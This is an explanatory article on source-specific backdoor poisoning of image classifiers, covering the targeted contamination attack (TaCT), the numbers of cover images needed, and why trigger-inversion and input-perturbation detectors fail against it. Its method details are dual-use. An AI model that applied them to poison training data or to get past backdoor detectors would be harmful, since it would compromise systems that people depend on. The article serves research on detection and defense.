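# Source-specific backdoors in image classifiers: the targeted contamination attack and detection by identity–variation decomposition

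## Backdoor poisoning and the representations that defenders inspect

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. The classifier labels ordinary pictures correctly, but when a picture carries a pattern called the trigger, it returns a label the attacker chose. The most familiar backdoors respond to the trigger on any picture. A source-specific backdoor responds only if the picture also belongs to a class the attacker picked in advance, which makes it harder to find. In *Demon in the Variant* (2019; presented at USENIX Security in August 2021), Tang, Wang and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant one just by contributing bad training data, and that several detectors of the time missed it. They named this method the targeted contamination attack (TaCT). Their own detector, the Statistical Contamination Analyzer (SCAn), treats the features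 a network computes for an image as the sum of a part fixed by the image's class and a variation common to all classes.

### How a few training images plant a backdoor

Training adjusts a network's weights so that its predicted labels match the labels supplied with the training images as closely as possible. It does not check whether the supplied labels are correct.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted backdoors in traffic-sign classifiers using a set of 8,612 pictures of American signs in three broad classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied stop-sign pictures, pasted a small image about the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, labelled the copies as speed limits and added them to the training set. They trained one network for each of three stickers (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower), and the three networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of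 stickered stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on clean pictures was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained only on clean pictures, so a customer who tested them on ordinary pictures would have had little reason for suspicion. The researchers also put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

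The mislabelled copies look like ordinary stop signs except for the sticker. The network therefore has to use the sticker to fit the wrong labels while still classifying stop signs without a sticker correctly. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when a sticker was present.

In that scenario the attacker ran the whole training process. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied a weaker attacker who could only add pictures to the training data. With a collection of around 600,000 face images, 57 pictures of people wearing a digitally added pair of purple sunglasses, less than one in ten thousand, were enough for a success rate above 90%.

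Tang and colleagues write the insertion of a trigger as

A(x) = (1 − κ)·x + κ·δ

Here x is the clean picture, δ is the trigger's pattern, and κ is a mask that sets how strongly the pattern covers the picture at each pixel. For an opaque sticker, κ is 1 where the sticker sits and 0 elsewhere, which leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. For a faint overlay, κ has the same small value at every pixel. If κ = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern pixel of brightness 200 becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120. The attacker applies A to the training pictures, and again after deployment to any input they want the classifier to get wrong.

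### Triggers for every class and triggers for one

Suppose a company controls its doors with a face recogniser, and an attacker has planted a backdoor triggered by a certain pair of glasses. If the backdoor is source-agnostic, anyone who wears the glasses is recognised as the CEO (the target class). A source-specific backdoor works only for one person, such as a corrupt system administrator (the source class), and the system still identifies a colleague correctly if they borrow the glasses. To get this narrower behaviour, the attacker supplies mislabelled attack images of the administrator along with cover images, which show other people in the same glasses under their correct names.

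*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) calls the two kinds class-agnostic and class-specific, and observes that most attacks and countermeasures up to then concerned only the first. A tester who tries the glasses on a few employees picked at random will expose a source-agnostic backdoor at once but will almost always miss a source-specific one.

Describing a source-specific attack takes more than the attack success rate, which is the share of trigger-carrying pictures from the source class that the model assigns to the target class. A source-agnostic backdoor would also have a high success rate, so the description needs the off-source misclassification rate too, which is the share of trigger-carrying pictures from all other classes that the model assigns to the target class. An ideal source-specific backdoor has a high success rate and a low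 off-source rate, and leaves accuracy on trigger-free pictures unchanged. In practice, the off-source rate can be substantial. *T-Backdoor* (2026), which attacks spiking neural networks (networks that process streams of brief pulses), reports success rates of 79% to 84% with three source classes, but a "false trigger rate" of 27% to 41% for the remaining classes.

### What a representation is

A network turns a picture into a label in stages, and Tang and colleagues write the last of them out separately:

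F(x) = Softmax(L(R(x)))

The representation of an image x, written R(x), is the list of numbers that the network's penultimate layer outputs. The last layer, L, computes one score per class from that list, and the softmax function rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In the network that Tang and colleagues trained on German traffic signs, an image of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) has a representation of 512 numbers.

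Defenders inspect the representation R(x) because the final decision depends on nothing else about the picture, so two pictures with the same representation must receive the same label. Pictures with quite different representations can also receive the same label, and Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) used this fact to build a detector in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They reasoned that a genuine speed-limit sign gets its label because it has the features of a speed-limit sign, whereas a stickered stop sign gets the same label because it has the features of a stop sign and a sticker. In their experiments with digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the poisoned and legitimate items within a class formed two distinct clusters. Much of the argument over TaCT is about whether these clusters stay separate when the backdoor is source-specific.

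The mean of a set of representations is their average, taken coordinate by coordinate, and marks the centre of the cloud they form.

The covariance matrix describes the cloud's shape. Its diagonal entries give the spread of each coordinate around the mean, and the other entries measure how much each pair of coordinates varies together. For representations of 512 numbers, the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, which is a lot to estimate from a few hundred pictures.

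The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud of data points spreads most, and each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. Plotting only the first two can reveal structure in high-dimensional data. When Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, reduced 1,568 edge measurements per traffic sign to two components, the sign shapes separated. But two groups that overlap in such a plot may still be separate along a direction with less spread that the plot leaves out.

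The Gaussian, or normal, distribution is the bell curve. In many dimensions it is a cloud that is densest at the centre and thins out in ellipsoidal layers. Its mean μ and covariance S determine it completely. The density at a point r is proportional to exp(−½ (r − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ)), where (r − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ) is a squared distance from the centre that gives more weight to directions in which the cloud is narrow.

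### What the attacker and the defender control

In the threat model of Tang and colleagues, the attacker fully controls some of the sources of training data and can add any image to them under any label. The attacker cannot alter the training process or see the trained weights, but knows the network's architecture, the optimiser and its settings, and possibly the defense. In the face-recognition experiments of Chen and colleagues, the attacker succeeded without knowing any of this.

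These powers are fairly modest. An insider on a data-collection team would have them, and so would a stranger whose pictures end up in a dataset gathered from volunteers or the web. Researchers still assume the same division of control. *Checkerboard* (2026), for example, also confines the attacker to a limited subset of samples from outside sources, though it further requires every poisoned picture to keep its correct label.

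The defender has the training data and the finished model, so they can compute R(x) for any picture, but they do not interfere with the training. They also have a clean set, which is a small set of pictures known to be free of poison. Tang and colleagues expect it to come from the model provider's test data, and they varied its size between 10% and 1% of the training set.

In *SoK*, a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) describe a trusted holdout set as standard in the field. But they object that people who download models from public repositories often can't get clean training data, and they would prefer defenses that use similar pictures from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues designed Activation Clustering to work without trusted data. For the traffic signs, 1% of the training set is about 390 pictures, which one person could check by eye, at least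 when the trigger is visible. For a dataset of a million pictures, 1% is 10,000.

### Three questions for a detector

A defender may want to know whether the model is infected, which class the backdoor leads to, or which individual pictures are poisoned. Knowing which classes are infected also tells the defender whether the model is, but it doesn't identify the poisoned pictures. A defender who knows that the speed-limit class is infected must still find the stickered stop signs in it. The pictures may be training data, which the defender can examine all at once, or inputs that reach a deployed model one by one. SCAn mainly tests classes, but Tang and colleagues also adapted it to sort incoming pictures.

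The usual scores are the true positive rate, which is the share of poisoned items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate, the share of clean items that it flags. Neither means much until one knows what the items are. Take a detector that flags 95% of poisoned items and 5% of clean ones:

- If the items are pictures, in a training set of 40,000 with 800 poisoned, it catches 760 of those and throws out 1,960 good ones with them.
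- If the items are the 43 classes of a traffic-sign model, it raises about two false alarms per model. On a face recogniser with 647,608 classes it raises more than 32,000.

Precision, the share of flagged items that are poisoned, measures the problem directly and is 28% in the example with pictures. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, is 0.43 in that example. Most detectors produce a score and leave the threshold to the user, so papers often report the area under the curve (AUC) that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Abad and colleagues found no agreed set of metrics in the papers they surveyed, which is one reason results for the same detector can be hard to compare.

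### The datasets

Six labelled image datasets recur in this literature. They differ most in the number of classes and the number of images per class.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training images | Average per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 39,209 | 912 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | animals, plants, objects, people, scenes | 100 | 50,000 | 500 |
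| Tiny ImageNet | general objects, reduced in size | 200 | 100,000 | 500 |
| ILSVRC2012 | general objects | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 1,281 |
| MegaFace | faces | 647,608 | 4,019,408 | 6 |

The figures for the CIFAR sets come from Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, and the figures for Tiny ImageNet come from Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*. The other image counts come from Tang and colleagues, who list 1,001 classes for ILSVRC2012, while Abad and colleagues list the usual 1,000. Tang and colleagues' version of MegaFace is somewhat smaller than the one Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman (2017) released in *Level Playing Field for Million Scale Face Recognition*, which has 4.7 million photographs of 672,000 people.

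Stallkamp and colleagues took the GTSRB images from video filmed from a moving car and kept 30 frames of each physical sign. An average class of 912 training images therefore contains only about 30 different signs, which the table does not show. The classes also vary greatly in size.

Over 73% of the defenses that Abad and colleagues surveyed were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Only about a fifth were tested on ILSVRC2012, which they call ImageNet-1K. CIFAR-10 and MNIST have ten classes each, which gives a detector that looks for an outlier class very little to compare against. MegaFace has the opposite problem, with many classes but only about six images in each.

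## How targeted contamination makes a trigger work only on chosen classes

A backdoor can spread to other classes even when all the attack images come from one class. For example, an attacker who wants the network to misread only stop signs might put the trigger on stop signs, label them as speed limits and leave every other sign alone. Tang and colleagues tried this approach on the German traffic signs of GTSRB and found that the backdoor also affected the classes left alone.

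### A trigger learned on one class works on others

They took about 200 pictures from a single source class, or 0.5% of the training set, added a trigger and labelled them as class 0. After training a network on the result, they put the trigger on pictures of every class. The network assigned 99.6% of the triggered source-class pictures to class 0, as the attacker would want, but also 54.6% of triggered pictures overall. The source and target classes are only two of the 43, so most of that 54.6% must have come from signs that had no triggered pictures in the training set. The network's accuracy on clean pictures was 96.5%, compared with 96.4% for an uninfected network.

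The overall figure rose to 69.6% with two source classes, 78.2% with four, and 95.8% with ten, averaged over five rounds. More source classes also meant more images with source labels, so these runs alone do not show whether variety or quantity caused the rise.

Tang and colleagues then tested the trigger without a traffic sign, both by pasting it onto random images that belonged to no class and by fading out everything else in the attack images. Even the network with a single source class assigned at least 98.7% of these images to class 0, and the networks with two or more source classes assigned all of them to it.

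This is trigger dominance, meaning that the trigger alone determines the representation and the label, whatever else the image shows. In the single-source network, the trigger determined the label for 98.7% of images without a sign but only 54.6% of images showing a real sign of another class, which suggests that dominance was still incomplete. With ten source classes, the trigger failed on such signs only about 4% of the time.

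The trigger can spread less to other classes. *Februus* (2019), which proposes a defense that cuts triggers out of incoming pictures, tested a face-recognition backdoor with 50 of 170 people as source classes, apparently without any cover images. The trigger worked on 97.95% of pictures of those 50 people and on up to 17.7% of pictures of the others. That is far below 54.6%, but still high for an attacker who doesn't want anyone else to set off the backdoor by accident.

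### Why the network can ignore the sign

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) offer two explanations of trigger dominance, which they regard as heuristic and complementary. The first is that the network has to move a stop sign from its own class into another, so it learns a trigger signal strong enough to outweigh all the sign's features. The second is that the network learns a separate shortcut for the attack images, based on the trigger alone and unrelated to reading signs. Gu and colleagues found neurons in their traffic-sign networks that respond only to the sticker, which fits either explanation.

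A made-up example using last-layer scores shows why nothing in the training data prevents this. Suppose a clean stop sign scores 10 for "stop" and 2 for "speed limit". If the trigger adds 9 to the speed-limit score, the total of 11 beats 10 and the network fits its attack images. The trigger also adds 9 points on a yield sign, but the training set has no such picture, so misclassifying it doesn't raise the training loss. The yield sign would be misclassified if its own score led "speed limit" by 7, but not if it led by 12. Such a network would therefore misclassify triggered images from some of the other classes but not the rest, much as the single-source network did.

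### Adding triggered pictures with correct labels

TaCT adds the missing pictures, called cover images, from a few other classes. In the example, the training set now contains stop signs with the trigger, labelled "speed limit", and yield signs with the trigger, labelled "yield".

A fixed bonus for the speed-limit score can no longer fit both. It would have to exceed 8 to carry the stop signs over and stay below 7 to leave the yield signs alone. The label therefore has to depend on the trigger and the sign together:

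- A stop sign without the trigger is a stop sign.
- A stop sign with the trigger is a speed limit.
- A yield sign is a yield sign, with or without the trigger.

Tang and colleagues describe this as forcing the network to learn a more complicated "misclassification rule". Qi and colleagues, who use correctly labelled trigger images in their own attack, argue that the trigger signal can't be overwhelming and the network can't rely on the trigger alone, because it would then get those images wrong. They expect the representation of a triggered picture to become a more balanced mix of trigger and content.

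The attacker needs no more access than for an ordinary poisoning attack. The cover images may even be easier to slip in than the mislabelled attack images, because their labels are correct and someone checking them will find nothing wrong apart from the odd sticker.

*Februus* credits the paper on Neural Cleanse, a detector that tries to reconstruct triggers, with first drawing attention to backdoors limited to certain classes. Tang and colleagues note that earlier work mentioned such backdoors briefly but gave no details of how to plant one.

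### How many cover images it takes

On GTSRB, Tang and colleagues kept the attack images at 2% of the training set, about 784 images from one source class, and varied the number of cover images. The image counts below are based on a training set of 39,209 images.

| Cover images (share) | Cover images (number) | Off-source misclassification rate | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean pictures |
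|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39 | 12.1% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| 0.2% | 78 | 8.5% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| 0.3% | 118 | 7.6% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| 0.4% | 157 | 6.0% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| 0.5% | 196 | 5.7% | 96.3% | 96.8% |
| 0.6% | 235 | 4.8% | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| 0.7% | 274 | 4.7% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| 0.8% | 314 | 4.7% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| 0.9% | 353 | 4.8% | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| 1.0% | 392 | 4.7% | 98.0% | 96.5% |

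The first 39 cover images account for most of the drop in the off-source rate. In the single-source experiment without cover images, the trigger moved more than half of all pictures into the target class, even with a quarter as many attack images. Adding cover images lowers the off-source rate further until there are about 235 of them, after which it stays at 4.7% or 4.8%. The attack success rate varies by about a percentage point with no visible trend, so confining the trigger barely affects the attack's success on this dataset.

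Ordinary mistakes can explain only a little of the remaining 4.7%, because the network with 392 cover images misclassified 3.5% of clean pictures, and those errors could fall on any of 42 wrong classes. The backdoor therefore still affects about one in 21 triggered pictures from non-source classes. The rate may vary widely between classes, since a few that resemble the source class could account for most of these cases.

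The attack images are a small part of the training set but can be a large part of the target class. Added to a GTSRB class of average size, 784 attack images would make up 46% of the images with that label.

When comparing detectors, Tang and colleagues used 800 attack images and 400 cover images from two cover classes. During training, the network never sees the trigger on images from the 39 classes other than the source, target and cover classes. It has to generalize from the cover images to ignore the trigger in those classes too. For CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 attack images and 1,500 cover images from three cover classes.

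Much smaller amounts of contaminated data can also plant the backdoor. With 50 attack images and 50 cover images among the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues measured a success rate of 93.9%. This rate does not measure how well the trigger stayed confined to the chosen classes.

The attack's success also depends somewhat on the trigger. Tang and colleagues tried four triggers on each of four datasets, with 2% attack images and 1% cover images on GTSRB, ILSVRC2012 and MegaFace. Three of the triggers succeeded on 93.4% to 99.3% of source-class pictures, while the fourth succeeded on 81.4% to 84.6%.

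### Leaks in other experiments

Other groups have had more trouble confining the trigger. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *CASSOCK*, built a plain attack with a small square as the trigger, 5% attack images and 5% cover images. Averaged over six runs with randomly chosen source and target classes, the results were:

| Dataset | Attack success rate | Off-source misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|
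| MNIST | 97.2% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 13.7% |
| GTSRB | 93.4% | 15.1% |

The off-source rate on GTSRB is about three times the 4.7% that Tang and colleagues reached. The two experiments differ in network, image size and choice of classes, so it is hard to say what causes the gap. Wang and colleagues also had little reason to tune this attack, since they used it as a baseline for their own.

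On CIFAR-10, they tested how the two rates change with the mixture of attack and cover images. When they held the cover images at 10% and raised the attack images from 10% to 60%, both the success rate and the off-source rate rose. When they held the attack images at 10% and raised the cover images instead, both rates fell. We would expect this trade-off if attack images strengthen the trigger for every class and cover images weaken it for every class, including the source class. The trade-off is barely visible in the GTSRB table above, where there are never more than half as many cover images as attack images.

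On a set of 13,233 face pictures of 5,749 people, with sunglasses as the trigger, Wang and colleagues could reduce the off-source rate to 0%, but the baseline attack then succeeded only 48.7% of the time. They suspect this was because the task is difficult.

The attacker did better in another face-recognition experiment. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) reports off-source rates between 0.6% and 1.7% with 50 attack images from one person. The rate fell as the number of cover images grew, and the paper concludes that the ratio of cover images to attack images must be set properly. Cover images clearly work, but an attacker who can't see the trained model would have to guess this ratio or test ratios on a similar model.

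A network must also recognise the source class reliably to confine a trigger to it. When Wang and colleagues replaced an eight-layer network with the much deeper ResNet50, the success rate rose slightly and the off-source rate fell. The spiking networks in *T-Backdoor* had much higher off-source rates, and they correctly classified only about 67% of all clean inputs and about half of those from the source classes. Using more source classes also made the trigger harder to confine in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where the off-source rate rose along with the success rate.

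### What the principal components show

If the trigger no longer dominates, the representations of attack images should also change. To look for this change, Tang and colleagues plotted representations along their first two principal components.

The analysis begins with attacks that use no cover images. One plot shows triggered images from source classes 3 and 5 alongside normal images from the target class 0. In a clean network, all three groups are separate. In an infected network, the two triggered groups mix so that their original classes can no longer be distinguished, but they stay separate from the normal images of class 0.

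A second pair of plots compares the target class with and without cover images. Attack images and normal images form two separate clouds without cover images, but mix completely once they are added. Tang and colleagues conclude that the representations of attack images have become almost indistinguishable from normal ones, which they use to explain why TaCT defeats several detectors. They found that the mixing was strongest when the trigger was small and in the centre of the picture.

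The two plots do not carry equal weight as evidence. Each principal component is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in a representation. If a straight line separates two groups in the plot, the corresponding flat boundary separates the same points in all 512 dimensions. A clear gap in the plot is therefore proof of a gap in the full space. (This does not hold for t-SNE, another plotting method that Tang and colleagues used, because it bends the space to keep neighbouring points together.)

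Overlap in the plot proves much less, since the gap may lie along a direction that the plot leaves out. Suppose a share p of the pictures in the target class are attack images, and the centres of the two groups lie a distance d apart. If each group has variance σ² along the line between the centres, the variance of the whole class along that line is

σ² + p(1 − p)d²

If σ = 1, d = 5 and p = 0.46, the variance is about 7.2. If lighting and viewing angle produce a variance of 10 in each of two other directions, the first two components will show lighting and angle, and the groups will lie on top of each other in the plot. Yet if both groups are Gaussian, a cut halfway between their centres would put more than 99% of the pictures on the correct side.

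A fairer test is to look for the best boundary in the full space. Qi and colleagues did this for several other attacks with a support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that best separates two labelled groups, and then plotted each picture's distance from that boundary. Such a search can instead overstate the separation. In 512 dimensions, a flat boundary can perfectly split almost any 513 points, however they are labelled, so a perfect split of a few hundred pictures means little unless it also holds for pictures left out of the search. Qi and colleagues ran less risk of this because their representations had only 64 numbers and their target class had about 5,000 pictures.

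The search also requires knowing which pictures are poisoned. A defender doesn't have that information, and without it, a boundary may be very hard to find even if it exists. The overlap between poisoned and clean pictures is therefore a problem for a defender who relies on simple clustering, even if a hidden gap remains between them.

How much the representations of poisoned and clean images overlap also depends on the training. Qi and colleagues saw a notable separation under TaCT when they trained with standard data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops the images. SCAn needs some difference to remain, because it works by detecting two groups within the target class.

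## Why trigger inversion and input-perturbation tests miss the attack

Several detectors don't need the training data, only the finished model and some clean pictures, which are often all that a person who downloads a classifier has. Tang and colleagues tested TaCT against four of these detectors.

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) and *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) scan a model before anyone uses it. *Neural Cleanse* reconstructs a possible trigger for each class, and *ABS* searches for single neurons that can force a label. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) and *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) check pictures one at a time as they reach a deployed model. *STRIP* blends each picture with others, while *SentiNet* cuts out the part that most influenced the label and pastes it onto other pictures.

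All four methods depend on trigger dominance, meaning that the trigger alone decides the label. Such a trigger keeps working when it is moved to a different picture or when another picture is laid over the original. A TaCT trigger works only if the image also belongs to the source class.

The table shows the share of clean items each detector flagged when Tang and colleagues set its threshold to catch 95% of infected items.

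| Detector | Items | Dataset | False positive rate, source-agnostic backdoor | False positive rate, TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | classes | GTSRB | 9.4% | 95.3% |
| Neural Cleanse | classes | CIFAR-10 | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| STRIP | pictures | GTSRB | 1.82% | 75.4% |
| STRIP | pictures | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 21.6% |
| SentiNet | pictures | GTSRB | 0.08% | 82.6% |
| SentiNet | pictures | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 85.9% |
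| ABS | models | CIFAR-10 | not reported | 64.3% |

A detector that flags items at random has to flag 95% of the clean ones to catch 95% of the infected ones. Neural Cleanse does no better than this, and only STRIP on CIFAR-10 keeps much of its detection power.

The four papers that introduced these detectors acknowledge this limitation. Chou and colleagues limit their claims to "universal" attacks, which work on any picture, and the other three papers each say that backdoors restricted to certain classes are harder to detect or beyond their method.

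### Neural Cleanse: the smallest pattern for each class

Neural Cleanse measures how large a pattern is needed to move every picture into each class. If a sticker makes the classifier label any traffic sign as a speed limit, a pattern as small as the sticker is enough for the speed-limit class. The yield class, which has no backdoor, needs a much larger pattern, because the pattern has to outweigh the features of all the other signs.

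The defender supplies the model and a set X of clean pictures. For each class t, the program searches for the mask κ and pattern δ that minimise

Σ ℓ(t, F((1 − κ)·x + κ·δ)) + λ·‖κ‖₁, summed over the pictures x in X

The loss ℓ is small when the network F assigns the altered picture to class t. The L1 norm ‖κ‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values over all pixels, so an opaque 4 × 4 pixel sticker has a norm of 16. The weight λ sets how strongly the search favours small patterns, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the pattern still moves more than 99% of the clean pictures into t. On a GTSRB network with a white 4 × 4 square as the trigger, the search found a pattern with a norm of 14.7 in the same place as the square.

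This gives one norm per class. An outlier test then picks out any class whose norm is unusually small:

anomaly index of t = |norm of t − median norm| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the norms from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the norms follow a normal distribution. A class counts as infected if its norm is below the median and its index exceeds 2. If the median norm were 100 and the MAD 20, a norm of 16 would have an index of 2.8 and a norm of 60 an index of 1.3. Wang and colleagues tried the test on six infected models and their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for every infected model and below 2 for every clean one.

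Trigger inversion works because the size of the trigger sets an upper limit on the norm of the pattern found for the target class. That limit holds only if the trigger changes how the model classifies images of every class. Under TaCT, the sticker changes the classification of stop signs only, so a pattern that makes the model label 99% of all images "speed limit" must be large enough to override the features of yield signs, warning signs and every other class. The norm for the target class is therefore about as large as the norm for any other.

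To measure this, Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 infected GTSRB models, using each of the 43 classes as the target with 32 different triggers (four patterns in eight positions). They then ran the original Neural Cleanse code on the models with the threshold at 2.

| | Target classes | Innocent classes |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (index above 2) | 89 | 3,096 |
| Not flagged | 1,287 | 54,696 |

Neural Cleanse found 89 of the 1,376 target classes, a recall of 6.5%. Of the 3,185 classes it flagged, 2.8% were targets. Picking classes at random would give 2.3%, since one class in 43 is a target.

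Neural Cleanse also flagged 3,096 of the 57,792 classes with no backdoor, or 5.4%, so a target class was only 1.1 percentage points more likely to be flagged. With 1,376 target classes, chance alone would shift their flag rate by about 0.6 points either way, so the results are barely distinguishable from those of a test that ignores the backdoor. A defender would also have had to deal with more than two false alarms per model.

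A smaller experiment by Tang and colleagues supports this explanation. They ran Neural Cleanse on five infected models whose triggers worked on different shares of all pictures. The larger the share, the smaller the norm for the target class. At a share of 50%, the norm fell below the first quartile of the other classes' norms, and they count it as an outlier at that share and above. That criterion is generous, since a quarter of the other classes also fall below the first quartile, but the trend is the expected one. With enough cover images, the off-source rate is only about 5%, far below the share at which the norm begins to stand out.

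### STRIP: blending the picture with others

STRIP takes one incoming picture and blends it with N clean pictures drawn at random from the defender's collection. Gao and colleagues mostly used N = 100, though 10 were enough on GTSRB. For each blend the network returns a probability y_i for every class i, and STRIP computes the entropy

H_n = −Σ y_i log₂ y_i, summed over the classes i

It then averages H_n over the N blends to get a single score H for the picture. Entropy measures how unsure the network is. It is 0 if one class has all the probability, 1 if two classes share it equally, and about 5.4 if it is spread evenly over the 43 classes of GTSRB. (Strictly speaking, H reflects the network's doubt about each blend, and not how much the labels differ from one blend to the next.)

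A clean stop sign blended with a yield sign makes an ambiguous picture, so the entropy of the network's prediction is fairly high. If the stop sign carries a source-agnostic trigger, the trigger is still visible in the blend, and the network classifies the blend as a speed limit sign with near certainty. Entropy near 0 therefore indicates a trigger.

The defender can set the threshold without having seen a trigger. They compute H for many clean pictures, fit a normal distribution to the scores, and choose the value below which, say, 1% of clean pictures fall. On GTSRB, the clean scores had a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.19, which put the 1% threshold at 0.081. All 2,000 trigger-carrying pictures that Gao and colleagues tested scored below it.

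Blending breaks the combination of trigger and source class that TaCT relies on. It fades the stop sign and lays another sign over it, so the network is less likely to output "speed limit", and its uncertainty is similar to its uncertainty on a clean picture.

Gao and colleagues tested a source-specific backdoor on CIFAR-10, with seven source classes, from airplanes to frogs, and horses as the target. The trigger caused 98.2% of source-class images to be classified as horses, but it did the same to 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks, which were not source classes. They mention in a footnote that planting this backdoor requires what Tang and colleagues later called cover images.

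In that experiment, the entropy scores of clean and trigger-carrying pictures had visibly different distributions. Gao and colleagues still concluded that STRIP is not effective on such backdoors, because a defender who has no trigger-carrying pictures for comparison can't tell where to set the threshold. Their case was also fairly easy for STRIP, because seven of the ten classes were sources, so most of the pictures drawn for blending came from a class on which the trigger works.

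Tang and colleagues used a single source class and a test set of 4,000 pictures, half of them with the trigger. To catch 95% of the pictures with the trigger on GTSRB, STRIP had to flag 75.4% of the clean ones, compared with 1.82% for a source-agnostic backdoor. They then gave STRIP an advantage that no real defender would have, by blending each picture only with clean pictures from the source class. A stop sign with a sticker is then blended only with other stop signs, so the combination of trigger and source class should survive. The false positive rate fell only to 54.2%. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the blending itself, which destroys some features of the source class even when both pictures belong to it.

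On CIFAR-10, the false positive rate under TaCT was only 21.6%. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes. When STRIP draws 100 pictures at random from ten equal classes, about ten come from the source class, and the trigger may work in those ten blends. With 43 classes, only two or three of the pictures come from the source class.

The number of classes can't be the whole explanation. Even if those ten blends had an entropy of exactly 0, the average would fall by only a tenth. That is too small to stand out in the CIFAR-10 tests of Gao and colleagues, where the standard deviation of the clean scores was almost a third of their mean. The number of classes also plays no part when every blend uses a source-class picture, yet the false positive rate was then 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and 54.2% on GTSRB. The CIFAR-10 backdoor evidently survived blending better, perhaps because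 of the pictures, the network or the larger share of cover images, but the experiment can't separate these.

STRIP's remaining advantage on CIFAR-10 is also fragile, because to catch 99% of the images with the trigger instead of 95%, it had to flag 71.8% of the clean ones.

### SentiNet and ABS

When the network labels an incoming picture, SentiNet uses Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map from the network's gradients, to find the regions that contributed most to that label. It cuts out the hottest region, pastes it onto clean test pictures (100 in most of Chou and colleagues' experiments), and counts how many now receive the original picture's label. A large region may change labels by covering up the object, so SentiNet also fills the same area with random noise and records how confident the network remains. If the region changes many labels but the noise barely lowers the network's confidence,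 the region probably contains a trigger. SentiNet fits a curve to the results for clean pictures and flags any picture whose result lies well beyond it. On average it caught 96% of attacks and passed 95% of clean pictures, but it caught 85% of attacks that used the one backdoor planted by poisoning, in a road-sign detector that Gu and colleagues had built.

Under TaCT, SentiNet pastes the trigger mostly onto pictures from classes where it has no effect. Tang and colleagues gave SentiNet the exact trigger pattern, so a better heat map would not have helped. The pasting test still failed. Trigger-carrying pictures looked like clean ones in the test, with few changed labels and high confidence, and the false positive rate on GTSRB rose from 0.08% to 82.6%. A defender who pasted the region only onto pictures of the source class should see the labels change, but would have to know that class or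 try every one.

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) tests a network's individual neurons and needs as little as one clean picture per class. It runs a picture through the network and varies one neuron's output, holding the other neurons in the layer fixed, while recording the score of every class. A neuron is suspect if some range of its output lifts the same class far above all the others, whatever the picture shows. ABS then searches for an input pattern that drives the neuron into that range, and reports a backdoor if the pattern makes the network assign clean pictures to that class. Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 infected and 144 clean models and detected over 90% of the infected ones in most settings. ABS assumes that the trigger works on pictures of any class and that a single neuron is enough to raise the target's score, and they note that later attacks might break these assumptions.

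TaCT breaks the assumption about classes. Tang and colleagues suggest that it may also break the assumption about neurons, because the network has to combine the trigger with features of the source class, and several neurons could be involved. But a network could also learn a single neuron that responds to the combination. On 320 infected and 320 clean models trained on CIFAR-10, the only dataset the released program supported, ABS had to flag 64.3% of the clean models to catch 95% of the infected ones, and 97.1% to catch 99%.

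### Searching every pair of classes

A trigger that works only on stop signs still shows up as a small pattern if the search uses only stop-sign images. Wang and colleagues therefore propose running the Neural Cleanse optimisation separately for each pair of source and target classes, drawing X only from the source class, and looking for outliers among the norms for all pairs. They report that this version detected a backdoor they had planted between two digits in an MNIST network, but they left a detailed evaluation to future work. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) later reported 83% accuracy for a version of ABS that scans class pairs, against 53% for Neural Cleanse, on a small set of traffic-sign models.

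The drawback is the number of runs, because a model with N classes has N(N − 1) ordered pairs of source and target. Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce the extra computation from a factor of N to a factor of log N, which would mean about N log₂ N runs. Tang and colleagues reply that this saving disappears under TaCT and the computation remains on the order of N².

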